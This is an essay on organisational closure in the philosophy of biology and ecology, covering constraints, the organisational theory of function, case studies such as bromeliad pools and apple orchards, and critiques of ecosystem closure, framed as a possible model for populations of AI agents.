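# Ecosystem-level closure without individuality as a model for populations of AI agents

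## What does it mean for a system to be closed?

In theoretical biology, a system has organisational closure when its parts keep one another in existence. Nei Nunes-Neto, Alvaro Moreno and Charbel El-Hani argued in 2014 that an ecosystem can be closed in this sense, because its species supply one another with conditions they need to persist. Could a population of AI agents sustain itself in the same way, and would that population then be an agent in its own right?

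An AI agent is a software system, built on an AI model, that plans and acts through tools such as a web browser or a payment account. Calling it an agent doesn't answer the second question, because philosophers of biology reserve "agent" for a system that distinguishes itself from its surroundings, regulates its own interactions with them and can succeed or fail by its own standard. Both questions depend on what closure is, and its definition starts from a distinction between processes and constraints.

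### Processes and constraints

A process is a change or flow of matter or energy in a body, or of computation, data or money in software. A constraint channels a process and stays unchanged by it for as long as the process takes. Blood vessels are a standard example. According to El-Hani, Coutinho and Leite (2025), in *Closure of Constraints and the Individuation of Causal Systems in Biology*, blood goes round the human body three times a minute, so one circuit takes about 20 seconds. During that time, the vessels determine where the blood can go, and the flow leaves their shape unchanged.

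To be a constraint on a process at a given time scale, something must make a difference to the process, and the process must leave intact the features that make that difference. Montévil and Mossio (2015), in *Biological organisation as closure of constraints*, apply both conditions to blood vessels. The vessels carry oxygen to the neighbourhood of every cell, whereas without them it would only diffuse. Their layout is unchanged after the oxygen has passed from lung to cell. Over much longer periods the layout does change, because the body grows new vessels. So whether something is a constraint depends on the process and the time scale. A vessel constrains blood flow over seconds, but on the time scale of tissue growth it is a product of other processes.

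Enzymes, the proteins that speed up chemical reactions, fit the same pattern. An enzyme changes briefly when it binds the molecule it works on, but it returns to its starting state by the end of the reaction. The reaction could in principle happen without it, though perhaps only over centuries. On this view, constraints add no energy or matter to the processes they channel. Montévil and Mossio argue that this holds even for the heart, which seems to push energy into the blood. In their account, the energy comes from chemical stores in the muscle cells, which each beat draws down. The constraint is the heart's architecture, which turns the release of that energy into a directed push and is still there after the beat.

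### Mutual dependence

Constraints wear out. A cell, for example, has to keep replacing its enzymes, and it needs ribosomes, which assemble proteins, to make new ones. Here the enzyme is the dependent constraint and the ribosome is the enabling constraint (Montévil and Mossio use the term "generative").

Closure is what results when such dependences run back on themselves. Moreno and Matteo Mossio set out the definition in their book *Biological Autonomy* (2015), and El-Hani and colleagues restate it. A set of constraints C is closed if every member Ci meets two conditions:

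- Ci depends directly on at least one other member of C;
- at least one other member of C depends on Ci.

Montévil and Mossio call closure strict only if C also cannot be split into two closed sets. Without this condition, two unconnected cells in separate dishes would count as one closed system.

A much simplified cell, for example, has only three constraints: the ribosomes, the enzymes that make fats for the membrane, and the membrane itself.

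| Constraint | What it channels | What it helps to rebuild | What it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ribosomes | The joining of amino acids into proteins | The enzymes | The membrane |
| Enzymes | The reactions that turn nutrients into fats | The membrane | The ribosomes |
| Membrane | The traffic of molecules into and out of the cell | The ribosomes, by keeping their ingredients concentrated enough to assemble | The enzymes |

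Every row has an entry in both of the last two columns, so every constraint is both enabling and dependent. Without the enzymes, the membrane is not renewed and decays. Once it leaks, the ingredients for new ribosomes escape, and without ribosomes no new enzymes form. No smaller group within the three is closed, so the set also cannot be split into separate closed sets.

In a real cell, many constraints depend on both the membrane and the ribosomes, so the dependencies don't form a simple ring. Montévil and Mossio concede that any description of closure in a living system is partial. When working with a partial description, they ascribe closure only to the largest set of mutually dependent constraints it contains. By this rule, a liver inside a body is not a closed system. The rule is a problem when whole organisms depend on one another, because it could imply that only the group is closed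 and none of the organisms in it are.

The ring also has a consequence for timing. Each constraint works at a certain pace, and its replacement takes place at the pace of whatever enables it. Suppose that all three constraints did their work faster than the cell could replace them. Writing T for the time each one takes to do its work, this would require

T(enzymes) < T(ribosomes) < T(membrane) < T(enzymes),

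which is impossible. Unless all the paces are equal, at least one constraint in a ring must work more slowly than its own replacement. Montévil and Mossio give the example of alkaline phosphatase, an enzyme that guides the hardening of bone and that cells produce much faster than bone hardens. A constraint of this sort is stable only while the faster production behind it runs on steadily. It also follows that no snapshot can show closure. To describe it in an adult mammal, one has to take in processes that last a fraction of a second and others that last a good part of the animal's life.

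The word "directly" in the definition excludes some looser arrangements. Dependence is direct, roughly, when the enabling constraint acts on the last step in producing the relevant feature. Montévil and Mossio imagine a group of people in which some hunt and others cook. Everyone depends on both to eat, but other steps come between the hunt and the meal, so the dependence on hunting is presumably indirect. They decline to treat the group as one closed system, though they admit the case needs a finer description. This is a weakness in the definition, because whether a dependence counts as direct may depend on how an observer divides a chain of supply into steps.

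### Open to energy and matter

In a closed system, the constraints that channel energy and matter depend on one another for their upkeep, but the system is not self-sufficient. The cell in the example constantly takes in nutrients and sheds heat and waste, and it would die if this flow stopped.

Closure also holds only relative to boundary conditions, which are outside conditions that shape a system without being part of what it maintains. Suppose the cell lives in a rock pool. The basin enables the cell's constraints by keeping the water in place, but it lies outside the closed set because it depends on none of them. An enzyme that the cell releases also lies outside the set if it helps only a neighbouring cell, because it enables nothing in the set that produced it. El-Hani and colleagues treat such one-way constraints as the links between one closed system and others. They conclude that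 physical location does not determine what belongs to a system. A bacterium inside a human body is part of that body's closed organisation only if it both needs some of the constraints there and helps to produce some of them.

The pairing of openness with closure goes back to the psychologist Jean Piaget, who argued in 1967 that biologists' picture of organisms as open systems was incomplete without a circular order. Francisco Varela and Humberto Maturana developed an account of living things as systems that produce themselves, and by the late 1970s Varela held that every autonomous system is organisationally closed. Robert Rosen located closure among efficient causes. In a catalysed reaction, the efficient cause is the enzyme rather than the material it transforms. Stuart Kauffman linked closure to physics by describing a cycle in which constraints make released energy do work and some of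 that work rebuilds the constraints. Montévil and Mossio place their own account at the intersection of Rosen's and Kauffman's. Rubin, Roli and colleagues (2026) trace this history in more detail in *Genealogies of organizational closure*, and complain that people often mistake feedback loops and recursive algorithms for closure. Their complaint is clearly relevant when the candidate system is software, because software is full of both.

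### Cycles that are not closed

In the water cycle, clouds bring rain, rain feeds springs and rivers, rivers fill lakes and seas, and clouds form from these again, so each stage seems to maintain the next. Mossio and Bich (2014), in *What makes biological organisation teleological?*, disagree with Toepfer (2012), who was ready to count circular systems of this kind as goal-directed. The definition of a constraint explains why. A constraint channels a process while staying intact, but rain becomes the river. Every stage is material for the next, and the channelling comes from boundary conditions, such as the ground and the sun, that the cycle does not maintain.

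The contrast is clear for the water but less clear for a river bed, which steers the water and is carved by it over centuries. The bed and the water are at most one structure and one flow that sustain each other. A candle flame is a loop of this kind because it keeps the temperature high enough for burning, vaporises wax and draws in oxygen. The rolling cells of liquid that form in a pan above a heat source are another example. In *Emergence, closure and inter-level causation in biological systems*, Mossio, Bich and Moreno (2013) call such systems self-maintaining but reserve closure for networks in which several constraints depend on one another and none could maintain itself alone.

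The philosopher Justin Garson objects that the definition of closure fits many simple systems that nobody would call alive. Rider (2024), in *Closure of Constraints as a Theoretical Model*, replies that Garson is wrong to read the theory as a definition of life. Rider takes it as a deliberately general model, to be judged by how well it guides experimental work. The reply is fair, but if lifeless things can be closed, then closure in a population of AI agents would be weak evidence that the population resembles an organism. Montévil and Mossio already accept that a closed system need not be an organism, though they hold that every organism is closed.

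Ordinary machines such as computers lack closure because their components do not disintegrate when the machine is taken apart. Mossio and Bich thought closure highly unlikely outside biology, because they presumed that anything complex enough to achieve it would already be biological, or close to it. They said that the evidence had not settled the matter.

### Functions without a designer

Closure has drawn philosophers' attention largely because it might help explain what a function is. Saying that the function of the heart is to pump blood helps explain why hearts exist, and it also sets a standard that a failing heart does not meet. A knife's maker or user supplies the standard for the knife. Organisms have no maker, so most philosophers have turned to natural selection. On their account, the function of a trait is the effect for which selection favoured its earlier instances. In *An Organizational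 Account of Biological Functions*, Mossio, Saborido and Moreno (2009) object that a function defined this way may have nothing to do with what the trait contributes to the organism now. Other philosophers identify functions with present contributions to some capacity of a system. Mossio and his co-authors find this too lax because it cannot properly distinguish functions from useful accidents or breakdowns.

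Their own proposal, the organisational account, grounds functions in closure. In the version that Saborido, Mossio and Moreno (2011), in *Biological Organization and Cross-Generation Functions*, give, a trait T of a system S has a function if and only if:

1. T contributes to the maintenance of the organisation of S;
2. the organisation of S exerts some of the constraints that produce and maintain T;
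3. S realises closure.

The heart passes this test because its pumping carries nutrients to the cells and waste away from them, the body produces and maintains the heart, and the body is closed. The parts of a flame have no functions because they all combine into a single structure, with no division of labour among them. In 2009 the same three philosophers still called a flame closed, but they ruled out functions in it by also requiring that the system produce distinct structures with distinct contributions. By 2011 they had made that requirement part of the definition of closure.

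The standard of success comes from the same loop. A closed system lasts only while its constraints keep acting in certain ways, so its conditions of existence distinguish what its parts must do from what else they happen to do. Saborido and colleagues call these requirements intrinsic norms, because no outside observer imposes them. A heart that stops pumping, for example, fails to meet a requirement of the body that maintains it. Such norms specify what must happen for the organisation to continue, but not whether its continuing is good for anything else.

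A part can have a function without being vital. Some organisms survive the breakdown of a part by shifting to another way of maintaining themselves that does not require it. Mossio and colleagues hold that the part nonetheless had a function relative to the organism's earlier way of maintaining itself.

Reproducing itself well is not enough to give something a function. Some earlier versions of the account tied a trait's function to its role in reproducing that trait, and Saborido and colleagues point out that these versions might have to assign a function to a cancerous tumour, which reproduces itself very well. Their version does not, because the tumour works against the maintenance of the body as a whole.

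## How can an ecosystem be closed?

Ecologists often ascribe functions to parts of an ecosystem, such as the decomposers in a soil or a tree species in a forest, although nobody designed the forest for a purpose. Sometimes they use "function" to mean only a change in the ecosystem, the working of the whole, or a benefit that people draw from it. Often, though, they mean the role a part plays in keeping the whole going. Nunes-Neto, Moreno and El-Hani (2014) set out to explain this last sense in *Function in ecology*.

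Nunes-Neto and colleagues found that philosophers of ecology tacitly agreed that theories of function based on natural selection don't work for ecosystems, and that the philosopher Robert Cummins's theory, which defines a part's function as its contribution to a capacity of the whole, does. The problem with Cummins's theory is that the researcher picks the capacity. A beetle that kills pines contributes to a forest's capacity to burn, and the theory gives no reason to call that less of a function than holding the soil together. Nunes-Neto and colleagues reject both approaches and use the organisational account instead. If an ecosystem is closed, its own conditions of persistence determine which effects of its parts are functions.

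*Why the liberality criterion is dysfunctional for theories of ecological function* (2025) lists this answer as one of four general theories that philosophers still defend. The others are selected effects, systemic capacity (Cummins's approach) and persistence enhancement, which bases a part's function on how much it helps the ecosystem last.

### The definition

Under the 2014 definition, an ecological function is a "precise (differentiated) effect" of a constraining action on the flow of matter and energy. An item of biodiversity performs this action within an "ecosystem closure of constraints". *Function and normativity in social-ecological systems* (Nunes-Neto, Saborido and colleagues, 2016) repeats this definition and builds on it.

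In an ecosystem, the process is the flow of matter and energy. A constraining action channels this flow by reducing its degrees of freedom, the number of ways it could go. For example, a carbon atom in the open air can drift almost anywhere, but it has far fewer routes once a leaf has built it into a sugar.

The effect has to be precise because any part has many effects, most of them irrelevant to the system's survival. Sfara and El-Hani (2023), in *Ecosystem health and malfunctions*, point out that a heart makes a thumping sound as well as pumping blood, but the body would last just as well without the sound. Their ecological example is a bee that carries pollen between flowers while feeding on nectar. Feeding keeps the bee alive, but carrying pollen is the effect that matters to the ecosystem. A general benefit isn't enough either. Suppose a shrub only makes a hillside slightly damper,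 which helps any plant with similar needs. That might explain why some plant of this kind persists there, but not why this shrub does, so the effect doesn't lead back to the shrub.

An item of biodiversity is a biological entity or activity that contributes directly to maintaining an ecosystem by taking an active part in at least one constraining action there. It can be a single trait of an organism, a whole organism, a population, a species, or a functional group, which is a set of species that do the same kind of work. Because items can differ so much in size, whether an ecosystem counts as closed can depend on how coarsely someone divides it. Animals need plants, so a dependence is easy to find if "plants" are treated as one item, but a particular species of grass may be dispensable because another can take its place.

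"Closure of constraints" means the same for an ecosystem as for a cell, so every item in the set must be both enabling and dependent. An item outside the set may greatly affect the ecosystem and still have no function in it.

The definition also gives a standard for judging the ecosystem's parts. If disease leaves many bees too weak to forage, for example, they pollinate less than the ecosystem needs. Sfara and El-Hani call an ecosystem unhealthy when such a decline threatens its self-maintenance and nothing else in it makes up for the loss.

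### Following the carbon

The standard example is a minimal ecosystem of producers, consumers and decomposers. These three functional groups are the constraints, and the flow of carbon atoms is the process. Both Nunes-Neto et al. and Sfara and El-Hani trace the carbon's route.

1. A carbon atom starts out in the air, in a molecule of carbon dioxide. A plant absorbs the molecule and, through photosynthesis, builds the atom into a larger molecule such as glucose. The atom becomes part of the plant.
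2. A herbivore eats a leaf, fruit or sprout. After digestion, some of the carbon becomes part of the animal.
3. The animal dies, or the plant sheds leaves and twigs. Fungi and bacteria break down the remains and turn them into nutrients that plants can take up.

All three groups also respire, which sends carbon dioxide back into the air.

| Group | What it channels | What it depends on | What depends on it |
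|---|---|---|---|
| Producers (plants) | Carbon from the air into plant tissue | Decomposers, for nutrients in the soil | Consumers, for food; decomposers, for dead leaves, fruits and twigs |
| Consumers (herbivores) | Carbon from plant tissue into animal tissue | Producers, for food | Decomposers, for carcasses |
| Decomposers (fungi, bacteria) | Carbon in dead matter, as they break it down | Producers and consumers, for dead matter | Producers, for nutrients |

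Organisms can count as constraints because they stay intact while they do this work. A leaf keeps its structure while it turns carbon dioxide into sugar, and so does a gut while a meal passes through. Over a season, the same carbon goes into new leaves and new gut lining, so organisms are constraints only on the shorter time scale, as blood vessels are.

The loop depends less on herbivores than the table suggests. Decomposers can live on fallen leaves, so plants and decomposers would form a closed pair without herbivores. Herbivores belong to the set only if some decomposers need what herbivores leave behind. Nunes-Neto and colleagues add that herbivores depend on decomposers, which feed the plants that herbivores eat. That dependence is indirect, but the definition requires only one direct dependence, and herbivores already depend directly on plants.

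An ecosystem's closure lies in how its organisms depend on one another, not in the cycling of carbon. The organisms channel the flow of material, which the stages of the water cycle don't do. Carbon also follows a different route from these dependences, since plants take their carbon from the air but need decomposers for nutrients such as nitrogen, phosphorus and potassium. An ecosystem could take in all its carbon from outside and lose it again, and still be closed if its members depended on one another in the right way.

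Eating blurs the line between constraint and material, because a plant is material for the animal that eats it, much as rain is material for a river. Nunes-Neto and colleagues (2016) distinguish material contributions from functional ones. On that reading, the eaten leaf is a material contribution, while the plants' function is to fix carbon, which they can keep doing only if enough of them survive the grazing.

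Each of these organisms acts to maintain itself, and its ecological function is a by-product. Closure requires species to depend on one another now, but they do not need a common past. Sfara and El-Hani give the example of kiwifruit in New Zealand. The plant comes from China, and the New Zealand crop depends for pollination largely on honey bees, which probably originated in Africa or Asia, and on bumble bees from Europe, North Africa and the Near East. People brought all of them to New Zealand.

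### The pool in a bromeliad

Nunes-Neto and colleagues chose a bromeliad ecosystem for their own case study in 2014. Bromeliads are a family of plants that grow almost entirely in the Americas. In several species, the bases of the leaves form a tank that fills with rain, and insect larvae, algae and microorganisms live in the water. Ecologists use these pools as natural laboratories because they are small, have clear edges and can be numerous. Young tropical forest can have about ten bromeliads per square metre.

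Fieldwork suggests how the plant and animals in such pools might depend on each other. The bromeliad holds the water that the aquatic animals need to live there, and it takes up nitrogen from the pool. It takes up more where the pool has more invertebrate species. Predators also increase uptake, as Ngai and Srivastava found in 2006, because they eat insect larvae that would otherwise mature and fly off, taking nitrogen with them. So the bromeliad is plausibly both enabling, through its tank, and dependent, through its nitrogen supply. But this evidence doesn't quite meet the definition, since a plant that benefits from extra nitrogen could perhaps survive without it.

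Much of the food in the pool is dead matter from outside, such as leaves from the trees above. Those trees are a boundary condition, because they feed the pool and don't need it. But the pool also has its own producers. Brouard, Le Jeune and colleagues (2011), in *Are Algae Relevant to the Detritus-Based Food Web in Tank-Bromeliads?*, incubated samples from one bromeliad species for 24 hours to see what mosquito larvae ate. The most common alga was a significant part of their diet, along with protozoa and rotifers (microscopic animals). They conclude that the algae might support a second food web that doesn't start from dead matter. If they are right, the pool contains all three groups from the carbon example.

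Insects leave the pool as adults and microorganisms arrive from elsewhere, so it isn't sealed. It is still a favourable case for the theory because it is so compact. Lean, in *Invasive Species and Natural Function in Ecology*, denies that large ecosystems have normative functions of this kind.

### When fire counts as a part

The 2014 definition covers only living things and their activities. It leaves out a beaver's dam, even though the dam channels water and the beavers both maintain it and depend on it. In *The organizational approach of ecological systems* (2018), Nunes-Neto, El-Hani and Lefevre announced a broader range of functional items. In 2020, El-Hani and Nunes-Neto admitted abiotic (non-living) items, provided that the ecosystem controls them, so that they are dependent as well as enabling. The dam easily meets this condition.

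A harder case is fire in the larch and Scots pine forests of Eurasia, which Sfara and El-Hani discuss using 2018 work by Archibald and colleagues. Larches are deciduous and the pines drop their dead lower branches, so a fire usually spreads along the ground without reaching the treetops. These ground fires probably kill young spruces before they can reproduce. Spruces make intense crown fires more likely. By keeping the spruces out, the ground fires preserve the mix of trees that keeps fires on the ground. In eastern Siberia, light fires also open up patches of soil where larch seeds can germinate, although more intense or frequent fires may upset the balance.

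The constraint here is best understood as the fire regime, meaning how often and how fiercely the forest burns over the years. The regime persists through generations of seedlings and affects which of them survive, whereas a single fire, like a candle flame, consumes its fuel and goes out. The argument depends on a link between ground fires and dead spruces that Sfara and El-Hani report only as probable.

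Fire counts as part of the closed set only where the vegetation governs the fire regime and the regime in turn sustains the vegetation. If drought and lightning determine how a region burns regardless of what grows there, fire is a boundary condition, even if some of the plants benefit from it. This test can distinguish between things that have the same effect. For example, lightning and certain soil bacteria both turn nitrogen from the air into forms that plants can use. The bacteria have an ecological function if they also live off the ecosystem they supply, while lightning has none if the storms don't depend on the plants.

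### Orchards and their growers

In 2016 Nunes-Neto and colleagues extended the account to social-ecological systems, such as farms, fisheries and cities, in which people and other species depend on one another. They distinguish these from purely social systems, such as an internet communication network, where one can arguably neglect the ecological components.

Their case is apple production in Chapada Diamantina, in the Brazilian state of Bahia, where a farming district and a national park form one system. They divide this system into four levels.

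| Level | What belongs to it | Example from the orchards |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Flow of matter | The process | Carbon in the fruit |
| 2. Ecological constraints | Items of biodiversity that channel the flow | Apple trees, wild bees, soil organisms |
| 3. First-order social norms | What people presuppose that other species should do | Bees should pollinate enough flowers for the planned harvest |
| 4. Second-order social norms | What people should do and value | Farming laws, education, the lending policy of public banks |

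Each level acts on the one below it rather than containing it. Ecological constraints act on the flow of matter, farming practices act on the ecological constraints, and laws and policies act on farming practices. Nunes-Neto and colleagues define the two upper levels by norms instead of by groups of people because one person can act at both. For example, a farmer works at the third level when planting trees and at the fourth when debating agricultural law.

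At the second level, they describe trees, bees and soil organisms as depending on one another in a ring. The trees need nutrients that soil organisms release, the bees need the trees' flowers, and the soil organisms need the bees because without pollination there would be no fruit to decompose. This last dependence is weak. It is indirect, since the fruit has to grow and fall before anything decomposes it, and the growers presumably take most of the crop. Soil organisms can also live on fallen leaves.

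A more convincing loop includes the growers. Nunes-Neto and colleagues concede that domesticated apple trees can't reproduce by themselves and depend directly on people to do so. They think this is generally true of domesticated species, which they call biocultural objects because people partly created them. The growers depend on the trees for their living. Bees are also part of this loop, because the trees need them to set fruit and supply them with flowers, though wild bees near a national park presumably have other flowers to visit.

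The apple trees' dependence on people doesn't rule out closure, because closure doesn't require self-sufficiency. But this dependence does affect where the closed set ends. A description that leaves out the growers treats them as a boundary condition, even though the trees would eventually disappear without them. The same choice about whether to include people arises with software that they copy, pay for and restart.

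Nunes-Neto and colleagues identify natural norms with basic functions, such as pollination, and social norms with regulatory functions, which modulate the basic ones. For example, a public bank that lends to agroecological farms rather than to agribusiness changes what growers do, which indirectly affects the bees and the soil. This is regulation in a loose sense. In the stricter sense that bears on agency, a dedicated part of the system has to detect a disturbance and change how the rest works. A grower who notices a poor fruit set and stops spraying comes close to that, but a lending policy that nobody revises when the bees decline doesn't. The role of regulation in social-ecological systems is among the questions the 2016 paper leaves for later research.

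Social norms can also destroy what they modulate. Nunes-Neto and colleagues say that farming practices and public policies are already affecting the wild bees and wild flowering plants in the case they discuss. They accept growers changing how much a tree flowers and fruits, but not violating the closure among its roots, trunk and leaves. They leave open whether social norms can in general serve human purposes without undermining the natural norms beneath them.

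They also doubt that technology alone could solve the problem, and mention robot bees as an example. By their definition, a robot that pollinated apple trees would enable other constraints in the orchard. To belong to the closed set, it would also have to depend on them, as it would if, for instance, income from the apples paid for its repair.

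## Are closed ecosystems common or rare?

The pool in a bromeliad is a favourable case for the organisational account, but ecologists also ascribe functions to species in forests, lakes and coral reefs. If few of these ecosystems are closed, the account explains few of the functions ecologists ascribe. Some critics argue that closure is rare. Others argue that ecologists don't need it, or that a rival theory covers more cases. The account's proponents reply that these critics expect more of a closed system than the definition requires.

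### Stability and closure

Lean grants that the plant, spiders and insects in a bromeliad may maintain one another, but argues that such cases are rare. The argument rests on a change of view within ecology. In the middle of the twentieth century, equilibrium ecologists tried to show that the populations in a community regulate one another's numbers. Their classic model, the Lotka–Volterra equations, describes x prey and y predators:

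dx/dt = ax − bxy

dy/dt = cxy − dy

Here a is the rate at which prey multiply, b the rate at which predators catch them, c the rate at which predators turn prey into young, and d the predators' death rate. When prey are plentiful, the predators increase and reduce the number of prey. Hunger then reduces the number of predators, the prey recover, and the cycle begins again.

Non-equilibrium ecologists see a community as an open collection of species that depends on local history and chance arrivals. Populations die out in one place and others move in. Lean argues that this turnover changes which species affect which, so the organisation that a species helped to maintain soon disappears. Only someone strongly committed to the equilibrium view could therefore treat ecosystems in general as self-maintaining units. Lean calls it an open empirical question which ecosystems are near equilibrium,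 but cites evidence that many tropical rainforests are far from it. The remaining candidates for self-maintaining units are mostly small systems in which a couple of populations live close together.

The account's proponents reply that species can still come to depend on one another after arriving by chance. Even Henry Gleason, the botanist whose 1926 work inspired the non-equilibrium view, didn't deny that species interact once they share a place. The ecologist Mark Vellend later grouped the causes of community patterns into four processes: dispersal, speciation, drift (random changes in numbers) and selection, which includes the effects species have on one another.

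The Lotka–Volterra equations support the proponents here because they show that stability and closure are different. The predators need the prey, but the prey multiply faster without the predators. Although the two populations regulate each other, the pair is not closed, because the prey depend on nothing in the model. Evidence against equilibrium is therefore not directly evidence against closure.

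Still, the reply shows only that closure is possible in a changing community. Frequent arrivals also make closure harder to detect. Suppose i predators a year arrive from elsewhere, so the second equation becomes dy/dt = cxy − dy + i. If the prey vanish, the number of predators settles at i/d, where arrivals balance deaths. A fieldworker would find predators there every year, although nothing in the place sustains them. A loop also has to last long enough for its members to replace one another. Trees that take decades to reproduce don't form a loop with pollinators that disappear after a few years, unless newcomers pollinate the trees instead.

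Lean adds that ecological systems are "rarely, if ever, closed systems". The proponents object that this confuses closure with isolation, since outside influences can act on a closed set. This answers the objection about open borders but not the objection about turnover. Closure also need not be confined to a small space. Fungi can connect the roots of many plants in a stand, exchange substances with them and affect how they grow. The proponents count such stands as candidates, though they concede that it is hard to say where a stand ends.

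The proponents also hold that closure comes in degrees. Montévil and Mossio used the phrase "tendency to closure" for organisms that depend on one another within a larger closed system. The proponents extend it to clusters of species that depend mostly on one another and partly on other clusters. They suggest measuring the degree of closure by counting the constraints that are both enabling and dependent.

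This reply is less convincing. A set either meets the two conditions of the definition or it doesn't, and the count only measures the set's size. Suppose that 20 of a forest's 1,000 species depend on one another, and so do 6 of the 8 species in a pool. By the count, the forest is more closed, although almost all its species are outside the set. By proportion, the pool is more closed. How strongly the members control one another does vary by degree, but that affects whether the system is an individual, not whether it is closed.

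### Do ecologists need closure?

In *Ecological Functions in Ecosystem Ecology*, Odenbaugh (2018) objects that ecosystem ecologists rarely provide evidence of closure. If they ascribe functions without that evidence, they presumably mean something less demanding by "function". In *Functions in Ecosystem Ecology*, Odenbaugh (2019) defends the systemic capacity account, a version of Cummins's theory, and applies it to biodiversity experiments.

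This account requires little, as a well-known experiment shows. In work published in 1966, the ecologist Robert Paine repeatedly removed the starfish *Pisaster* from rock pools on the shore. Its preferred prey, a mussel, multiplied and crowded out the other species. Lean points out that the starfish had been maintaining several things, including the number of species and the pattern of relations among them. The starfish has a function relative to whichever of these a researcher chooses to explain.

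The experiment doesn't establish closure. The other species depend on the starfish to keep the mussels down, and the starfish depends on its prey. But if the starfish can live on mussels alone, it doesn't need the species it makes room for, and the mussels don't need the starfish. Ecologists would have to investigate separately whether the starfish depends on those species in return. Odenbaugh is right that they seldom do so, which means that nobody knows whether closure is common or rare.

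On the systemic capacity account, destructive species also have functions, such as the beetle that kills pines. Lean regards this as a merit. Feral goats in Australia, for example, have a function in spreading weeds, because they carry the seeds in their dung and turn over the soil where the weeds grow. Researchers can describe this function and decide separately whether to control the goats. Proponents of closure, by contrast, are willing to correct ecologists' usage where it conflicts with closure theory, as when ecologists ascribe a function to lightning.

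### Persistence without a loop

An account of function can keep a standard of success without requiring a closed loop. Dussault and Bouchard (2025), in *Generalized Selected Effects Functions and Ecology*, defend the persistence-enhancing account they developed in 2017. On this account, an item's function in an ecosystem is whatever it can do that contributes to the ecosystem's propensity to persist. The ecosystem doesn't have to maintain the item in return.

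Dussault and Bouchard argue that ecologists use this concept of function mainly to explain how ecosystems reliably carry out processes such as nutrient cycling, rather than why a species is present. They direct the argument at theories based on selection, but it also counts against the organisational account, which requires a function to help sustain whatever performs it. That requirement is meant to explain why the performer is present, which may not be what ecologists are asking.

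The four main theories give different verdicts on the starfish.

| Theory | An effect is a function if | Is keeping the mussels down a function of the starfish in the ecosystem? |
|---|---|---|
| Selected effects | Past selection favoured it | Only if selection acted on the community, or on starfish because of this effect |
| Systemic capacity | It contributes to a capacity that a researcher wants to explain | Yes, if the capacity is to support many species |
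| Persistence enhancement | It makes the ecosystem more likely to persist | Yes, if a pool full of mussels would no longer be the same ecosystem |
| Organisational | It is the effect of a constraint in a closed set | Only if the starfish also depends on species that need it |

The selected effects theory is hard to apply to whole ecosystems because they don't form lineages that reproduce. Lean allows a few exceptions, such as an orchid from Madagascar with a nectar tube a foot long and the moth whose proboscis matches it. Justin Garson has widened the theory so that selection can also occur when some things last longer than others. To avoid giving functions to beach rocks that erode at different speeds, Garson requires a population whose members affect one another's access to shared resources. Dussault and Bouchard doubt that ecosystems clearly meet this condition.

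Dussault and Bouchard's own account has a problem with identity. To say that a trait helped an ecosystem persist, we must be able to tell whether a changed ecosystem is still the same one or a new one in its place. Lean notes that New South Wales officially has ten kinds of dry sclerophyll forest, a type of eucalypt woodland, each with its own mix of species and soils. If salt in the soil causes one dominant tree to replace another, it is unclear whether the forest has persisted. Dussault and Bouchard conceded in 2017 that persistence may remain impossible to measure until someone specifies the conditions under which an ecosystem remains the same one. Closure could supply such a condition, that an ecosystem lasts as long as its loop of dependences does, but only for ecosystems that have such a loop.

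In 2017 they also argued that the organisational account is too narrow for research on how biodiversity affects ecosystems. One of their cases is a sink population, which would die out locally without constant immigration from a source population elsewhere. The proponents of closure reply that both populations can have functions in a larger system that contains them. This reply is incomplete, because both belong to a closed set only if the source also needs the sink, perhaps through other species. The source might just become more crowded if no individuals left.

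Another case is biodiversity itself. When drought reduces one species, a drought-tolerant species with a similar role can take over. The variety of species provides this protection, not any single species. The proponents admit that they would have to rework the notion of a constraint to include a property spread across the whole ecosystem. They see no obstacle in principle, but they haven't yet done it.

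These disputes assume that a good theory must count all the functions and exclude everything else. *Why the liberality criterion is dysfunctional for theories of ecological function* rejects this test. It describes an imaginary island where species A, B and C interact and a fourth species, T, sometimes arrives from a neighbouring island. In one version, a disturbance weakens the residents, T moves in and helps the island recover by spreading seeds, and the recovered residents then drive T out. The systemic capacity account allows several answers to whether T has a function there, and each conflicts with the test. The article concludes that all four theories fail the test, and that a theory is adequate if it improves understanding of the case.

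On the organisational account, T looks like a boundary condition, because the residents may need T to recover but T can live on the other island without them. A description that included both islands might give a different answer. If the article is right, a theory that fits few ecosystems may still be useful for those few. How often closure occurs is still a factual question, although the choice of units can affect the answer.

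### Modules in pollination networks

The proponents suggest looking for closure within parts of an ecosystem. In a network of species, a module is a group of species with more links to each other than to species outside the group. In 2007, Jens Olesen and colleagues searched for modules in 51 pollination networks, which together covered almost 10,000 species and 20,000 links. Of these networks, 29 (57%) were significantly modular. All the networks with more than 150 species were modular, and none with fewer than 50 were.

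The modular networks had 8.8 modules on average, and about 60% of their links connected species in the same module. An average module contained 32 species (26 pollinators and 6 plants). If such modules were closed, closure would involve many more populations than the couple Lean has in mind.

Olesen and colleagues also classified species by their position in the network. About 85% were peripheral, with few links, almost all within their own module. Module hubs, which have many links within their module, made up 3%, and connectors, which link different modules, made up 11%. The remaining 1% were both hubs and connectors. Losing a hub might break up its module, and losing connectors might split the network into separate modules. The proponents of closure think these positions could help identify species' functions and set conservation priorities.

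But a link in these networks means only that an animal visited a flower. Olesen and colleagues counted every visitor as a pollinator, even if it took nectar without carrying pollen. Even a visitor that carries pollen may have other food sources, and the plant may have other pollinators. The proponents concede that modules only narrow the search. One would still have to show that the linked species are constraints, and that each is both enabling and dependent.

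Urban parks show that species can cluster without maintaining one another. *Non-native plant integration into plant-insect pollinator networks in urban parks* reports 8,422 interactions between plants and pollinators. Every park had significant modules, about six on average, and some 83% of the plant species in a typical module were non-native. As with New Zealand's kiwifruit, their origin doesn't rule out closure. But gardeners presumably plant and replace many of them, and bees don't maintain a flower bed that would be there next year without them, however often they visit.

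The modules also depend on how researchers detect the links. *DNA metabarcoding data unveils invisible pollination networks* compared two records of one community.

In that comparison, direct observation of visits gave 153 links and a modularity score of 0.44, where higher scores mean more sharply separated modules. DNA from the pollen on the insects gave 612 links and a score of 0.29. The observers had missed many links, and the modules looked less distinct once those links were included.

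*Constructing more comprehensive pollination networks* describes a similar effect in a subalpine wetland. The network built from daytime visits had six modules, the one from daytime pollen had five, and the one from night-time pollen had nine. Combining all three records gave seven modules, and about a third of the species were connectors, compared with 11% in the networks of Olesen and colleagues. Module boundaries that change with the data collected are a poor guide to where a closed set ends.

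### Benefits for all comers

Some of Olesen's modules were star-shaped, with one hub, usually a plant, and between 3 and 51 visiting species that had no other links. Each visitor may need the plant. The plant needs visitors, but if it has 51, it probably doesn't need any particular one, so it is unclear whether a single visiting species is enabling, as the definition requires.

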